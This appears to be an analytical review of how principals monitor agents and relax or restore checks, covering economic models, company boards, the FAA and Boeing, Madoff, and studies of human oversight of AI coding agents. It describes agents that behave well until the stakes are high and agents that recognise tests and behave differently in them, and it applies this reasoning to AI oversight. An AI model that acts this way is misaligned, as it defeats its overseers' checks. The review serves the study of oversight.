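In the paper's baseline, θ is 0.7, f is 0.06, re-entry costs 0.05 and a restarted agent attracts a volume of 0.01, where a perfect, long-established reputation attracts 1. If β is 0.9, honest work is worth 0.6v to an agent with volume v, and stealing is worth about 0.7v − 0.045. The agent therefore works honestly until its volume reaches about 0.45 and then steals, so all of its earlier good conduct took place at volumes where stealing was worth less than honest work. If β is 0.95, honest work is worth 1.2v and the agent never steals. Gatta and colleagues relate β to how often clients arrive, so a busy agent has more reason to stay honest than one with occasional clients.

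The cost of starting again matters just as much. When β is 0.9, the agent steals at any volume if re-entry is free, but doesn't steal even at the highest volume if re-entry costs about 0.11. An agent that keeps its old identity after stealing is also more tempted to steal than one that must start over, because its long record still attracts some business.

These results are theoretical and include no data on how agents in such markets behave. The calculation also assumes that someone wants the money. For an AI agent, that may be the person or company controlling it, who can run many agents and lose little by abandoning one, so clients who check the agent's record may be relying on a reputation its owner doesn't need to protect.

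### Raising the stakes gradually

A principal can try to expose a disloyal agent while little is at stake. Suppose she thinks there is a 1% chance that an agent is disloyal, but doesn't know how large a task would tempt him. She divides the 1% equally among five ranges, each ten times larger than the one before. The lowest is $1,000 to $10,000 and the highest is $10 million to $100 million. Giving him a $100 million task immediately carries an expected loss of $1 million. If she first gives him one task at the top of each lower range, the expected loss over all five tasks is about $222,000. The last task accounts for $200,000 of that, because the smaller tasks can't expose an agent whom only the largest would tempt.

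A disloyal agent who can see that the principal is raising the stakes will wait. If each task is ten times larger than the one before, and he values a gain on the next task at 0.9 of an equal gain today, then cheating on the next task is worth nine times as much to him as cheating now. He behaves well until the $100 million task and cheats then, so the principal's expected loss is again $1 million.

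To make a disloyal agent cheat early, the principal has to multiply the stakes by less than 1/β from one task to the next, which is an increase of less than about 11% when β is 0.9. At that rate, going from $1,000 to $100 million takes at least 110 tasks, or about 1,150 if β is 0.99. A loyal agent spends all that time on work below his ability.

A principal who tests agents with gradually rising stakes has to keep to her schedule. If the stakes rise slowly enough, every disloyal agent cheats on the first $1,000 task, and she can be sure that anyone who doesn't is loyal. She would then like to skip straight to $100 million, but if agents expect her to do that, the disloyal ones behave on the first task and wait for the larger one. Joel Watson's *Starting Small and Renegotiation* (1999) studies two partners who doubt each other's intentions, start small, build up their relationship, and can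 renegotiate its pace.

*Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) gives another reason to begin with small stakes, which is to keep a disloyal party behaving well. In one example, a manufacturer knows more than a retailer about demand and recommends a retail price. The retailer may share the manufacturer's aims or be biased towards a different price. If the retailer acts on a bias, the manufacturer notices and stops giving useful information.

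When the possible bias is large and the manufacturer is suspicious enough at the start, stakes increase over time in the equilibrium that is best for both sides. In each period, a biased retailer is indifferent between acting on the bias and hiding it. With the payoffs in the paper, this requires each stake to be 4b² times the previous one, where b is the size of the bias on a scale that puts the right decision at either 0 or 1. If the bias is larger, stakes start smaller and grow faster. If b is 1 and there are five periods, the first has 0.3% of the total stakes and the last has 75%.

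The manufacturer doesn't try to expose a biased retailer immediately because he would rather share information with one than share none. But in the last period, any biased retailer acts on that bias. If b is 1, the manufacturer still tells the truth in that period even when he thinks there is an even chance that the retailer is biased. Steeply rising stakes therefore secure good conduct early but leave most of the risk until the end. A principal who wants to find out whether an agent is biased needs the stakes to rise slowly.

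### Checking the tasks that matter

The principal can also inspect large tasks instead of relying on the agent's record. If the agent has a 1% chance of being disloyal, a check that stops 90% of thefts saves an average of $900,000 on a $100 million task, so she should be willing to pay up to that much for it. The saving is the same no matter how many small tasks he has completed.

Random checks, which save money when the temptation is modest, work poorly at this size. Suppose an agent's future work is worth $1 million to him, and he could steal $100 million and disappear. If checks catch him with probability κ, he steals when

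(1 − κ) × $100 million > $1 million

so she has to catch him at least 99% of the time. That means checking nearly every such task with a nearly perfect check, and she may have no experience to tell her how well her checks work on a task this large.

The principal could instead test the agent with a task that appears to involve $100 million but doesn't. A disloyal agent who is fooled reveals himself, and she loses almost nothing. Suppose each test independently has an even chance of fooling him. Passing one test lowers the probability that he is disloyal from 1% to about 0.5%, and passing ten lowers it to about 0.001%.

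Repeated rehearsals may not be independent tests of an agent's loyalty. Suppose 1% of agents are disloyal, and half of those can always recognise a rehearsal while the other half never can. Passing the first rehearsal lowers the probability that an agent is disloyal to about 0.5%, and further rehearsals don't lower it any more. The first real $100 million task then still carries an expected loss of about $500,000. Some tasks, such as selling a whole company or taking command in a war, can't be rehearsed convincingly. If the principal can divide a task, she can limit the damage by releasing $1 million at a time and checking each result before the next payment, but this works only if she discovers a theft before she pays again.

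### Bonds and deferred pay

A principal can make betrayal unprofitable by holding something the agent would lose, instead of finding out whether the agent is loyal. In Gatta and colleagues' model, an agent deposits a sum in proportion to the business it handles and forfeits it if it steals. With β at 0.9, the agent in the baseline case steals once its volume passes 0.45. If tying up money costs the agent 2% of the deposit per period, a deposit of about 7% of volume keeps it honest at every volume. The deposit can be much smaller than the amount the agent could steal because the agent also values its future fees.

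If tying up money costs more per period than 1 − β, a larger deposit makes honest work less attractive, and it can increase the temptation to steal for an agent with a lot of business. Under the paper's assumptions, which include that the deposit's cost always stays below the fee, this never turns an honest agent into a thief.

*Collateral and Reputation* (2025) models a borrower whom lenders judge by whether he has defaulted before. It finds that being able to pledge an asset makes him more credible and gives him more scope to build a reputation. He prefers to borrow against the asset only when its price is neither very high nor very low compared with his other income, and otherwise he would sell it.

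The size of the bond depends on what the agent could gain, which may differ greatly from what the principal could lose. An agent who could steal $100 million and has $1 million of future earnings to protect needs a bond of at least $99 million. Few agents have that much, and an employer who withheld $100,000 a year from the agent's pay would need 990 years to accumulate it. But if the agent would gain only $2 million by doing $100 million of damage, a bond of $1 million is enough. The principal therefore has to know what a betrayal is worth to the agent, including anything a third party might pay for it.

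Deferred pay is a bond that the agent builds up through his work, so he doesn't need savings to post one. But he has little to lose at the start, and he has to believe that the principal will pay him in the end. Whoever holds the money gains by accusing him falsely, so he may insist that someone independent decide whether he broke the agreement. Neither a bond nor deferred pay deters an agent who expects to hide a betrayal or who wants something other than money.

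## Whether monitoring returns after a failure

Bonds and deferred pay discourage betrayal, but some agents will still fail, and the principal must then decide whether to resume monitoring. Her decision also helps explain why she stopped. If she stopped because the evidence was good, she should resume when the evidence turns bad. Under a delegation ratchet, she doesn't resume monitoring, or does so only partly.

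### The reversal test

A single failure may not be enough to bring checks back, even if the principal reasons perfectly. Suppose the principal with a uniform prior, who stops checking after 88 clean tasks, still hears about results, and the agent completes 500 clean tasks before he fails. Her estimated chance of failure is then 2/503, or 0.4%, still well below her 1.1% threshold, so she is right not to resume checking. She would resume only if the agent failed five times in a row after the 500 clean tasks.

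A principal who believes the agent is either careful or careless should react very differently. One failure proves to her that he is careless, so she should monitor him from then on. An observer therefore can't conclude that a principal is caught in a ratchet just because she doesn't react to a failure, or that she is overreacting just because she starts monitoring again.

A fair test compares how closely the principal monitors the agent at two moments, one when his record is improving and one after it has got worse. Her opinion of him, her confidence in that opinion, the stakes and the cost of checking all have to be the same at both moments. If she monitors as closely the second time, she is updating. If she monitors less, she has a ratchet, meaning that her monitoring fell as his record improved but did not fully return when it got worse.

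Outsiders can rarely see a principal's opinion of an agent, so they have to infer it from results. A principal may also respond to bad results by replacing the agent, in which case the successor gets the extra monitoring.

### A century of company boards

Company boards are a good place to try the test because companies publish their directors' names. Hermalin and Weisbach's theory predicts that a successful chief executive will bargain for a less independent board. *CEO-Board Dynamics* (Graham, Kim and Leary, 2019) uses 87,734 yearly observations of American listed companies from 1918 to 2011, covering more than 16,000 chief executives. The paper counts directors as independent if they have never been officers of the company and don't share the chief executive's surname. The average board has about ten directors, 58% of them independent.

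Most earlier studies compared companies with one another, which can mislead because, for example, family firms might have both long-serving executives and weak boards. Graham and colleagues compared each company with itself over time, allowing for general trends.

| Event | Change in the share of independent directors (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Chief executive stays one more year | −0.15 |
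| Company promotes an insider to chief executive | +0.58 in that year |
| Company promotes an insider after the last chief executive dies or falls seriously ill | +1.62 in that year |
| Company hires a chief executive from outside | −2.8 in that year, mostly recovered by the sixth year |

The effects are mostly in the direction the theory predicts, but they are tiny. One director makes up 10 percentage points of a ten-member board, so at 0.15 points a year a chief executive would need almost 70 years to replace one independent director with a dependent one. The rise in independence when an insider takes over is equivalent to about one company in 17 replacing one dependent director with an independent one. Some of that rise may occur because unsuccessful candidates for the top job, who are often insiders, leave the board. The larger rise after a death or illness is based on only 96 cases and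 is barely significant.

As updating predicts, boards became less independent under executives whose companies beat their industry in the first three years, and stayed about the same under the others. Graham and colleagues found no significant fall in independence when the whole industry did well, so boards don't seem to have rewarded executives for their industry's good luck.

None of this settles whether boards tighten monitoring again after a failure. The executives with poor early results had won no concessions, so their boards had nothing to take back. The informative cases are executives who did well for years and then badly. Graham and colleagues relate yearly changes in board independence to the last three years' results, but they fit one slope to good and bad results together. Their estimate therefore assumes, rather than tests, that a bad stretch adds as much independence as a good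 stretch removes.

### Firing an executive who used to succeed

Dismissal is a more direct response to failure. In the same data, poor results normally made a change of chief executive more likely, but current results made little difference if the company's profits or stock returns over the past three years were in the top quarter. Among executives who had served more than nine years, turnover was a little over half as sensitive to stock returns as usual.

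That could still be ordinary updating. Suppose a board initially rates an executive's ability at zero, the same as it expects from a replacement, and gives that rating the same weight as one year's results. An executive who scores −1 in his first year falls to −0.5 and loses his job. One who has scored +1 three times is rated 0.75, and a year at −1 lowers him only to 0.4. The board would want to replace him only after four such years in a row.

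Stock prices give a reason to doubt that boards are this careful. Graham and colleagues looked at 336 chief executives who died or left because of ill health between 1950 and 2011. The share price did about 3 percentage points better around the announcement when the executive had served a long time, chaired the board or founded the company than when he had none of these sources of power. If boards kept such people because they were the best available, losing one suddenly should be bad news for shareholders. Graham and colleagues read the rise mainly as a sign of entrenchment, meaning that the executive had become too hard to remove. They concede other readings, for instance that a company may have promised a successful executive generous future pay that it no longer owes once he dies.

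Weak boards also seem to last longer than strong ones. Of companies with boards in the least independent quarter in a given year, 58.5% were still in that quarter ten years later, compared with 46.0% for the most independent quarter. A ratchet would produce that pattern, but so would any company trait that changes slowly and favours insiders.

Hermalin's model implies closer monitoring of outsiders, yet the share of independent directors drops by 2.8 points when a firm hires one. Graham and colleagues suggest that a newcomer needs insiders on the board to explain the business to him. If so, the share reflects the need for advice as well as monitoring, and a fall in it doesn't necessarily mean less monitoring.

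### Studies that find no effect

Lee (2014), in *Board Dynamics*, reports that earlier researchers consistently found no significant link between a chief executive's ability and board independence when they followed the same company or the same executive over time. In data for 1996 to 2011, Graham and colleagues find a link between tenure and board independence when they compare different companies, but no significant link when they follow the same ones. The within-company effect they report comes from earlier decades, and it is so small that they need a very long sample to detect it.

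Part of the explanation is that, after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, American stock exchanges began requiring most of a company's directors to be independent. Chief executives then seem to have gained power in another way. After 2002, each extra year in the job raised their chance of also chairing the board by about half a percentage point more than it had before. A researcher who counted only independent directors would have concluded that monitoring no longer relaxed at all. *CEO Power and Board Dynamics* (Graham, Kim and Leary, 2017), an earlier version of the study, also found a weaker link between tenure and board independence during recessions and when activist investors targeted a company, so outside pressure may help restore monitoring.

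Lee tried to get around the weak data by building a model of the board and estimating it from 9,573 yearly observations of large and medium-sized American companies between 1998 and 2006. Directors in the model learn about the executive from each year's profits, then choose how many outsiders to have and whether to dismiss him. They are reluctant to dismiss him because they have ties to him or worry about their own careers, and having more outsiders on the board reduces this reluctance.

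Lee then simulated careers of up to fifteen years. The share of outsiders on the board rises from 68% to 74% under an executive of low ability and average ties, and falls from 68% to 66% under one of high ability, so boards tighten about three times as much as they relax. Directors gain a lot by bringing in allies when they want to remove a weak executive, but they have little reason to change anything under a strong one. The tightening would mostly not show up in real data, because weak executives tend to lose their jobs before it has gone far.

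The result depends on the model, which fails a formal test of fit at the 1% level. The slight relaxation under strong executives also depends on inside directors adding more to profits than outsiders do, but Lee's estimates of the two contributions are imprecise, and neither is statistically distinguishable from zero. The executive's ability accounts for less than half of the variation in board independence.

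Making a board more independent may also achieve little. Lee estimates that, for an executive of average ability with strong ties to his directors, moving from half outsiders to all outsiders cuts the directors' personal cost of dismissing him from $189 million to $159 million. Such a board could formally pass the reversal test and still keep a failing executive.

### Rules that bring the checks back

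Lenders and regulators often set rules in advance for closer monitoring after a failure, so that it doesn't depend on whether someone who has come to like or rely on the agent is willing to start checking again. Many bank loans contain covenants, which are promises such as keeping debt below a set multiple of earnings. If the borrower breaks one, the lender can demand repayment, and can use that threat to insist on tighter terms or more frequent reports. The US Environmental Protection Agency likewise treats plants with serious or repeated air-pollution violations as priority cases, which face closer scrutiny and larger penalties until they fix the problems.

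A rule that restores monitoring after a failure takes effect only when someone detects the failure, and lighter monitoring produces less evidence. Suppose a plant breaks a safety rule and keeps breaking it until an inspector notices, and each visit has a 50% chance of catching the violation. With visits every six months, the inspector takes nine months on average to find the problem. With a visit every two years, OSHA's minimum gap between workplace inspections, the average is three years. An agency that relaxes its schedule as a reward for a clean record and tightens it at the first violation is responding sensibly to the evidence, but it will tighten much later than its rules suggest.

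To an outside observer, the delay before a violation is discovered looks like a ratchet, in which monitoring falls and does not return. To tell the two apart, a researcher would have to measure the time to the next inspection from the discovery instead of from the violation.

### Boeing and the American aviation regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some manufacturers do part of its certification work. At Boeing, employees in a special unit act on the regulator's behalf. Investigators linked the 2018 and 2019 crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners to MCAS, the aircraft's flight-control software. Auditors found that by 2016 the FAA had delegated 87% of the aircraft's certification to Boeing, including the plans that covered MCAS, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*.

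It is unclear whether a good record led to that share. The MAX entered service only in 2017, so it had no operating record when the FAA made these decisions. At most, the FAA was relying on Boeing's history with earlier aircraft, and the audit gives little sign that the agency considered history at all. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General found in 2021 that the FAA had not yet adopted a risk-based approach to overseeing Boeing's unit. A regulator that doesn't match its oversight to risk isn't reducing its checks in proportion to the evidence. The auditors acknowledged the FAA's historically excellent safety record, but no one seems to have shown that this record caused the light oversight.

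The FAA's evidence was also incomplete, and the agency didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. House Democrats blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020). According to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*, their report accused Boeing of withholding crucial information from the regulator. Republicans on the committee called the report partisan.

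After the crashes, the FAA took some of the work back and later returned it in stages.

| Date | What the FAA did |
|---|---|
| 2019 | Stopped Boeing issuing airworthiness certificates, which confirm that a finished aircraft is safe to operate, for the 737 MAX |
| November 2020 | Finished recertifying the MAX, having judged the design changes itself |
| 2022 | Stopped Boeing issuing certificates for the 787, because of poor production quality |
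| 2024 | Limited MAX production to 38 a month after a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in January |
| May 2025 | Renewed the Boeing unit's general authority for three years |
| September 2025 | Let Boeing issue some certificates for both models, in alternate weeks |
| October 2025 | Raised the production limit to 42 a month |
| May 2026 | Supported an increase to 47 a month |
| July 2026 | Let Boeing issue all certificates for both models again |

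Boeing lost the authority to certify its finished MAX jets within months of the second crash and waited seven years to get all of it back, which seems to be the opposite of a delegation ratchet. The production limits reported by Yamat and Funk (2025) and AviationPros resemble those in Biais and colleagues' model, where the principal shrinks a project after losses.

However, the FAA mostly took back different work from the work that had gone wrong. Boeing's unit had handled MCAS during design certification, while an airworthiness certificate comes at the end of production. According to HSToday, the FAA did keep decisions on design changes during the recertification. But the unit kept its general authority to act for the regulator, and the FAA (2025) renewed it.

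Taking over the final check did not prevent the next failure either. The FAA had been issuing every MAX certificate itself for more than four years when the panel blew out in January 2024. An inspector looking at a finished aircraft can easily miss a fault hidden behind the cabin lining. In terms of the one-period rule, the restored monitoring had a low d for that kind of defect.

Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee concluded that, during recertification, Boeing had inappropriately influenced simulator tests of how quickly pilots would react to an MCAS failure. When the agent helps run the checks, renewed monitoring is weaker than it seems.

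The restoration was better designed. For eight months, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates in alternate weeks. The FAA (2026) then let Boeing issue all of them, having found that production quality was comparable whoever issued the certificates. Few principals compare an agent's work with and without direct checking this carefully. But Boeing's staff knew whose week it was and that the FAA was watching the outcome, so the trial is weaker evidence of how they will behave in five years.

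Comparable findings are good evidence about the common faults that turn up every week, but weak evidence about rare defects. At 42 MAX jets a month, each side would have certified about 170 in eight months. Even if Boeing had missed no serious fault in its share, the rule of three would only rule out a miss rate above roughly 2%.

Monitoring hasn't simply fallen back to its old level, either. The FAA says its inspectors will spend the time they save on earlier stages of production, where they can watch critical assembly work. In October 2026 it approved the largest 737 MAX, the MAX 10, which was the first airliner certified to the full extent of a 2020 reform law, according to Centre for Aviation's *US FAA certifies 737 MAX 10* (2026). A month later Boeing still had to complete an FAA audit before it could deliver aircraft from a new assembly line (Johnsson and Ostrower, *Boeing clears key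 regulatory hurdle*, 2026). So the evidence favours reversal, though it took two fatal crashes to start it.

### Madoff and Barings

Bernard Madoff, a New York financier, ran a fraudulent investment business that collapsed in December 2008. The Inspector General of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, reported in 2009 that the agency had received six substantive complaints about him since 1992 and carried out three examinations and two investigations. None of the five checked his supposed trades with an independent party, which would have exposed him. The staff were often inexperienced and accepted his explanations even when he contradicted himself.

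Counting inquiries would make it look as if the SEC responded every time it received bad news about Madoff. But each inquiry then improved his record, because he could tell nervous investors that the SEC had looked at his business. Suppose an investor thought there was an even chance that Madoff was a fraud, and believed that any one inquiry would catch a fraud 90% of the time. After five inquiries had found nothing, the investor would put the chance of fraud at about 0.001%. If each inquiry really had only a 5% chance of catching him, the investor should have put it at 44%.

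Bernard Madoff's standing as a former Nasdaq chairman may have made SEC staff readier to believe him, but the Inspector General's main findings concern inexperience and badly planned inquiries. His good reputation was partly the product of weak checks, whereas usually an agent builds a good record first and the checks relax afterwards.

Barings, a British merchant bank, collapsed in 1995 because of losses that one trader, Nick Leeson, had made and hidden. He controlled both the trading and the office that recorded it, and nobody was clearly responsible for supervising him, according to spinellis.gr's *Barings, Boeing, and Bots*. The official inquiry faulted managers for failing to understand the business, separate the two jobs or act on warnings.

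That account attributes the light supervision to muddled lines of responsibility, and it doesn't show that the bank relaxed because Leeson had done well. He could write his own record, and an agent who can conceal every loss looks the same on paper whether he is honest or not, so clean books should not change the principal's opinion of him. Only evidence from outside the books could have tested whether Barings would tighten its checks, and when warnings arrived, the bank failed to act on them.

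### What choosing disasters hides

These three cases are famous because they ended badly, which makes them a poor sample. Suppose that of 1,000 principals whose agents have long clean records, 800 have relaxed their checks and 200 have not, and 1% of each group suffer a disaster. Eight of the ten disasters then happen to principals who had relaxed, and an official inquiry into any of those eight would naturally dwell on the relaxed checks, although they made no difference. If relaxing had doubled the risk, 16 of 18 disasters would involve relaxed checks. The share would be 80% in the first scenario and 89% in the second, a difference that is hard to tell from a handful of disasters. Judging whether relaxing raises the risk also requires knowing how many principals relaxed and came to no harm.

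Studying only disasters is even more misleading about whether monitoring returns after a failure. Suppose 100 agents each make a small but worrying mistake, and 90 of their principals go back to careful checking and avoid anything worse. Of the ten who don't, two suffer a disaster. The 90 successes produce no inquiries or headlines. In both disasters, the principal ignored a warning, so a reader who sees only those cases might conclude that monitoring never returns, although it returned in 90% of cases.

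A disaster is also a poor test of whether a regulator habitually responds to evidence, because almost any regulator would take back some control after two crashes. A researcher would learn more by starting from small failures and recording what each principal did next, including those who did nothing and had no further trouble. The FAA's 2022 decision to stop Boeing certifying its own 787s would fit such a sample, because the regulator acted on faults it found in production rather than on a crash.

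## How closely people check AI agents as experience with them grows

Company boards and regulators seldom record how closely they watch an agent, but software can automatically log every time a person approves or stops an *AI agent*. These agents are AI systems that act through tools, for example by running code, editing files or sending messages. Most of the evidence on how people check them comes from programming, where companies adopted them first.

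### Automatic approval and interruptions

Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, asks the user to approve each action by default, but the user can turn on automatic approval and let it work alone. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared users with different amounts of experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work before the agent stops), compared with 5% for users with about 10 sessions.

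Anthropic interprets the two changes as a move from monitoring by approving each step to monitoring by interrupting the agent. Someone who approves every step can refuse a bad one, so she rarely needs to interrupt. With automatic approval, she has to step in while the agent is working. If so, counting approvals alone would overstate how far monitoring has fallen.

The switch to automatic approval could by itself raise the overall interruption rate from 5% to 9% of turns only if users interrupt about 1% of turns when they approve each step and 21% when they don't, assuming turns divide between the two settings as sessions do. That is possible, but if the gap is smaller, experienced users must also be interrupting for other reasons. For example, Anthropic suggests that they may take on harder tasks that need more human input.

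Users also interrupt agents for reasons other than checking their work. In a sample of 500,000, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, and 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others came from users who already had what they needed. If experienced users have the same mix of reasons, they supply context or corrections in roughly 3% of turns.

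The comparison may also partly reflect differences between users. It covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Such keen users may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start.

None of this shows whether users check too little, because that depends on how often the agent failed them and how much harm the failures did. Anthropic, which sells the agent, argues that people give it less freedom than it can handle. It notes that one of its models could complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person nearly five hours, while the longest turns in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes. The two figures aren't directly comparable, as Anthropic acknowledges, and a 50% success rate is a poor reason to stop checking.

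### What programmers say about permission requests

For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. About a third (33.6%) said they had become less careful with requests over time, and 31.8% said they supervise an agent less once it has performed reliably, which is what the one-period rule recommends.

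Their answers also suggest that they check more carefully when the stakes are higher, which a bored monitor would not do. About 77% look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, 70% watch more closely when the work is important or risky, and 56% would never give an agent full administrator rights.

People also check agents less for reasons unrelated to the agents' reliability. One interviewee with three hours to deliver a piece of work said he wouldn't read anything. A deadline leaves less time for checks, so skipping some may be sensible, but that reason should no longer apply once the deadline has passed. Another interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after repeatedly seeing the same kinds of request.

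Salerno and colleagues conclude that a tool shouldn't treat repeated approval as a settled preference, since it may reflect fatigue. They cite Anthropic's figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission requests. That rate could come from careful users whose agents make reasonable requests or from tired users who click without reading. To tell which, a researcher would have to know how the users respond to bad requests.

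The survey relies on self-reports, and people may overrate themselves. Of the respondents, 73% said they fully understood what their agents do, but almost half of the interviewees, who had to explain it, described partial understanding or none.

### Defects that pass the tests

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted errors in a coding agent's work, so they knew what a good check would find. Each of 36 participants completed six short Python tasks with the agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it failed the supplied tests, and a comment pointed to the problem. In the remaining two, it passed the tests but had a silent defect that broke one of the written requirements. The instructions warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

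Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, or 39%. The table shows how far they got.

| Stage | Tasks out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 28, two of them by another route |

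Most participants checked the agent's work, but in 23 of the tasks their checks were generic, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to look over its own code. In a billing task, for instance, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The supplied example didn't reveal this, but a charge followed by an equal refund would have, because the balance should then be zero.

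The experiment attached no penalty to missing a defect, and one participant said the tasks felt too unimportant to deserve more effort. A low detection rate could therefore reflect a reasonable choice to save effort, as Moray and Inagaki argued about automation complacency. But participants who had missed a defect rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of 43 cases. That is harder to excuse, because someone who skips a check to save effort should be less sure of the result.

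After the first three tasks, the experimenters showed participants how their solutions had done. Participants' confidence on the silent defects hardly changed (4.17 to 4.09), but the share they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They checked about as often as before, but their checks were better targeted. Either the feedback or practice may have caused this.

Participants also seemed to check more closely after a visible failure, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. A monitor who started with a uniform prior would put the chance of another failure at 67% after seeing one, and a success would lower that only to 50%. She would still have good reason to check, so the drop looks like an overreaction to a single good result. However, the 1 of 11 figure comes from only six people,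 and some defects were much harder to find than others. Overall, participants fixed about the same share of silent defects before seeing a visible failure (39%) as after it (40%).

### Whether overseers lose the skill they need

Experience with AI agents didn't help participants in that experiment find defects, but programming skill did. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. It therefore matters whether people keep their programming skill when an agent does the work.

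Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that an overseer who approves an agent's work does less of that work herself, so she loses practice in it, and new staff may never acquire the skill. The argument goes back to Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 described it as an irony of automation that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is for the rare occasion when she has to take over.

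A principal who follows the one-period rule checks less as her skill fades, because each check is worth less. If checking was how she kept up her skill, checking less makes it fade further, so she can follow the rule correctly at every step and end up unable to supervise at all.

Mitchell and colleagues' position paper contains no new data. It relies on research into older forms of automation, programmers' self-reports, and early work such as a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. None of these studies tracked people for several years as they oversaw agents. The link between Python skill and detection shows that skill is useful, but not that working with agents erodes it. Anthropic's rising interruption rate is evidence against such erosion, though five months is probably too short to reveal a loss of skill, and an interruption needn't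 mean that the user caught an error.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as it goes. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but doubt that people will read the explanations and logs. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 42% said they sometimes skip the agent's displayed reasoning because of lack of time, fatigue or too much information.

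Their remedies include regular work without AI, enforced breaks, and reviewers who gain nothing from approving the output. They also suggest planting known errors in the agent's work. This measures d directly, but a precise estimate requires many planted errors. If an overseer catches 8 out of 20, the estimate of d is 40%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 61%. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an employer could use the same data for workplace surveillance.

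### How AI agents check one another

People increasingly use AI agents in teams, where one agent may have to decide whether to check another. In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) measured this with a game in which four agents each solve one part of a password. An agent can pay one of its four coins to see a teammate's puzzle and solve it independently, or rely on the teammate's answer. An agent that submits a wrong password dies, and if nobody submits a password, a randomly chosen agent dies. Three agents were copies of the model under test, and the fourth followed a script so that Chen could control when it was right.

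To separate trust from general caution, Chen compared each model with a version of itself with no memory of earlier games. The table shows the average number of checks per game in games where the scripted teammate was right.

| Model | No memory of earlier games | Teammate always right | Teammate wrong in the first game only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
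| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

The first four models checked a reliable teammate about 60% to 85% less than a stranger. A failure in the first game mostly delayed this drop in checking, because there was no trust yet to lose, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 it made no difference on average. To test how failures affect established trust, Chen had the teammate fail twice after three good games. Claude Opus 4.6 then averaged 2.5 checks a game instead of 1.3, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 2.9 instead of 2.2.

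Checking fell again as the teammate kept giving right answers, but more slowly than for a teammate with no failures. This slower decline is the reverse of a delegation ratchet, and it isn't necessarily a bias. With a uniform prior, a teammate who is right ten times in a row has an estimated failure rate of 1 in 12. A teammate whose first answer is wrong needs 21 right answers in a row after that to reach the same estimate.

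The effect of timing is harder to reconcile with correct updating. Two failures in a row kept suspicion high for much longer than two failures four games apart. Claude Sonnet 4.6 aimed 57% of its checks at the teammate in the first case and 24% in the second, though an agent that counted failures would have had average estimates of 42% and 39%. Chen suggests that consecutive failures, unlike scattered ones, form a story about an unreliable teammate. The agents may also have known less than Chen did. They never saw who was wrong, and they couldn't tell which part of a failed password was at fault unless someone had checked.

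In this game, GPT-5.1 checked little and earned the most coins in every scenario. Gemini 2.5 Flash checked constantly and earned the fewest, and 99% of its deaths came from games in which nobody submitted a password. But an agent that trusted a wrong answer could lose at most its four coins, and the scripted teammate never tried to exploit anyone. Each condition also had only five or ten runs. The results show that several models adjust how much they check to a teammate's record, but give little evidence of how those models would behave if a single error could be catastrophic.

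### Corrected work hides the agent's own record

When an overseer corrects an agent as it works, the finished results reflect her corrections as well as the agent's ability. Suppose an agent working alone gets 10% of tasks wrong, and she catches and fixes two thirds of those errors, so only 3.3% of the finished work is wrong. If a check costs $50 and a failure costs $1,000, checking is worthwhile as long as the agent's own failure rate is above 7.5%. She should therefore keep checking, but if she mistakes the 3.3% for the agent's own failure rate, she will stop, and the error rate in the finished work will triple.

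Anthropic's records of its own staff partly address this worry. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. If success had depended mostly on those interventions, the success rate should have fallen with them. The agent therefore probably improved, though staff may also have learned to give better instructions, and Anthropic used Claude itself to judge which sessions had succeeded.

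A company can avoid the problem by counting every correction as a failure by the agent, which is easy when software logs corrections. It can also let the agent finish a random sample of low-stakes tasks without help and review the results afterwards.

### A new version is partly a new agent

The economic models mostly assume that an agent's type stays the same or changes at a known rate, but an AI agent's developer can replace the model behind it overnight under the same product name.

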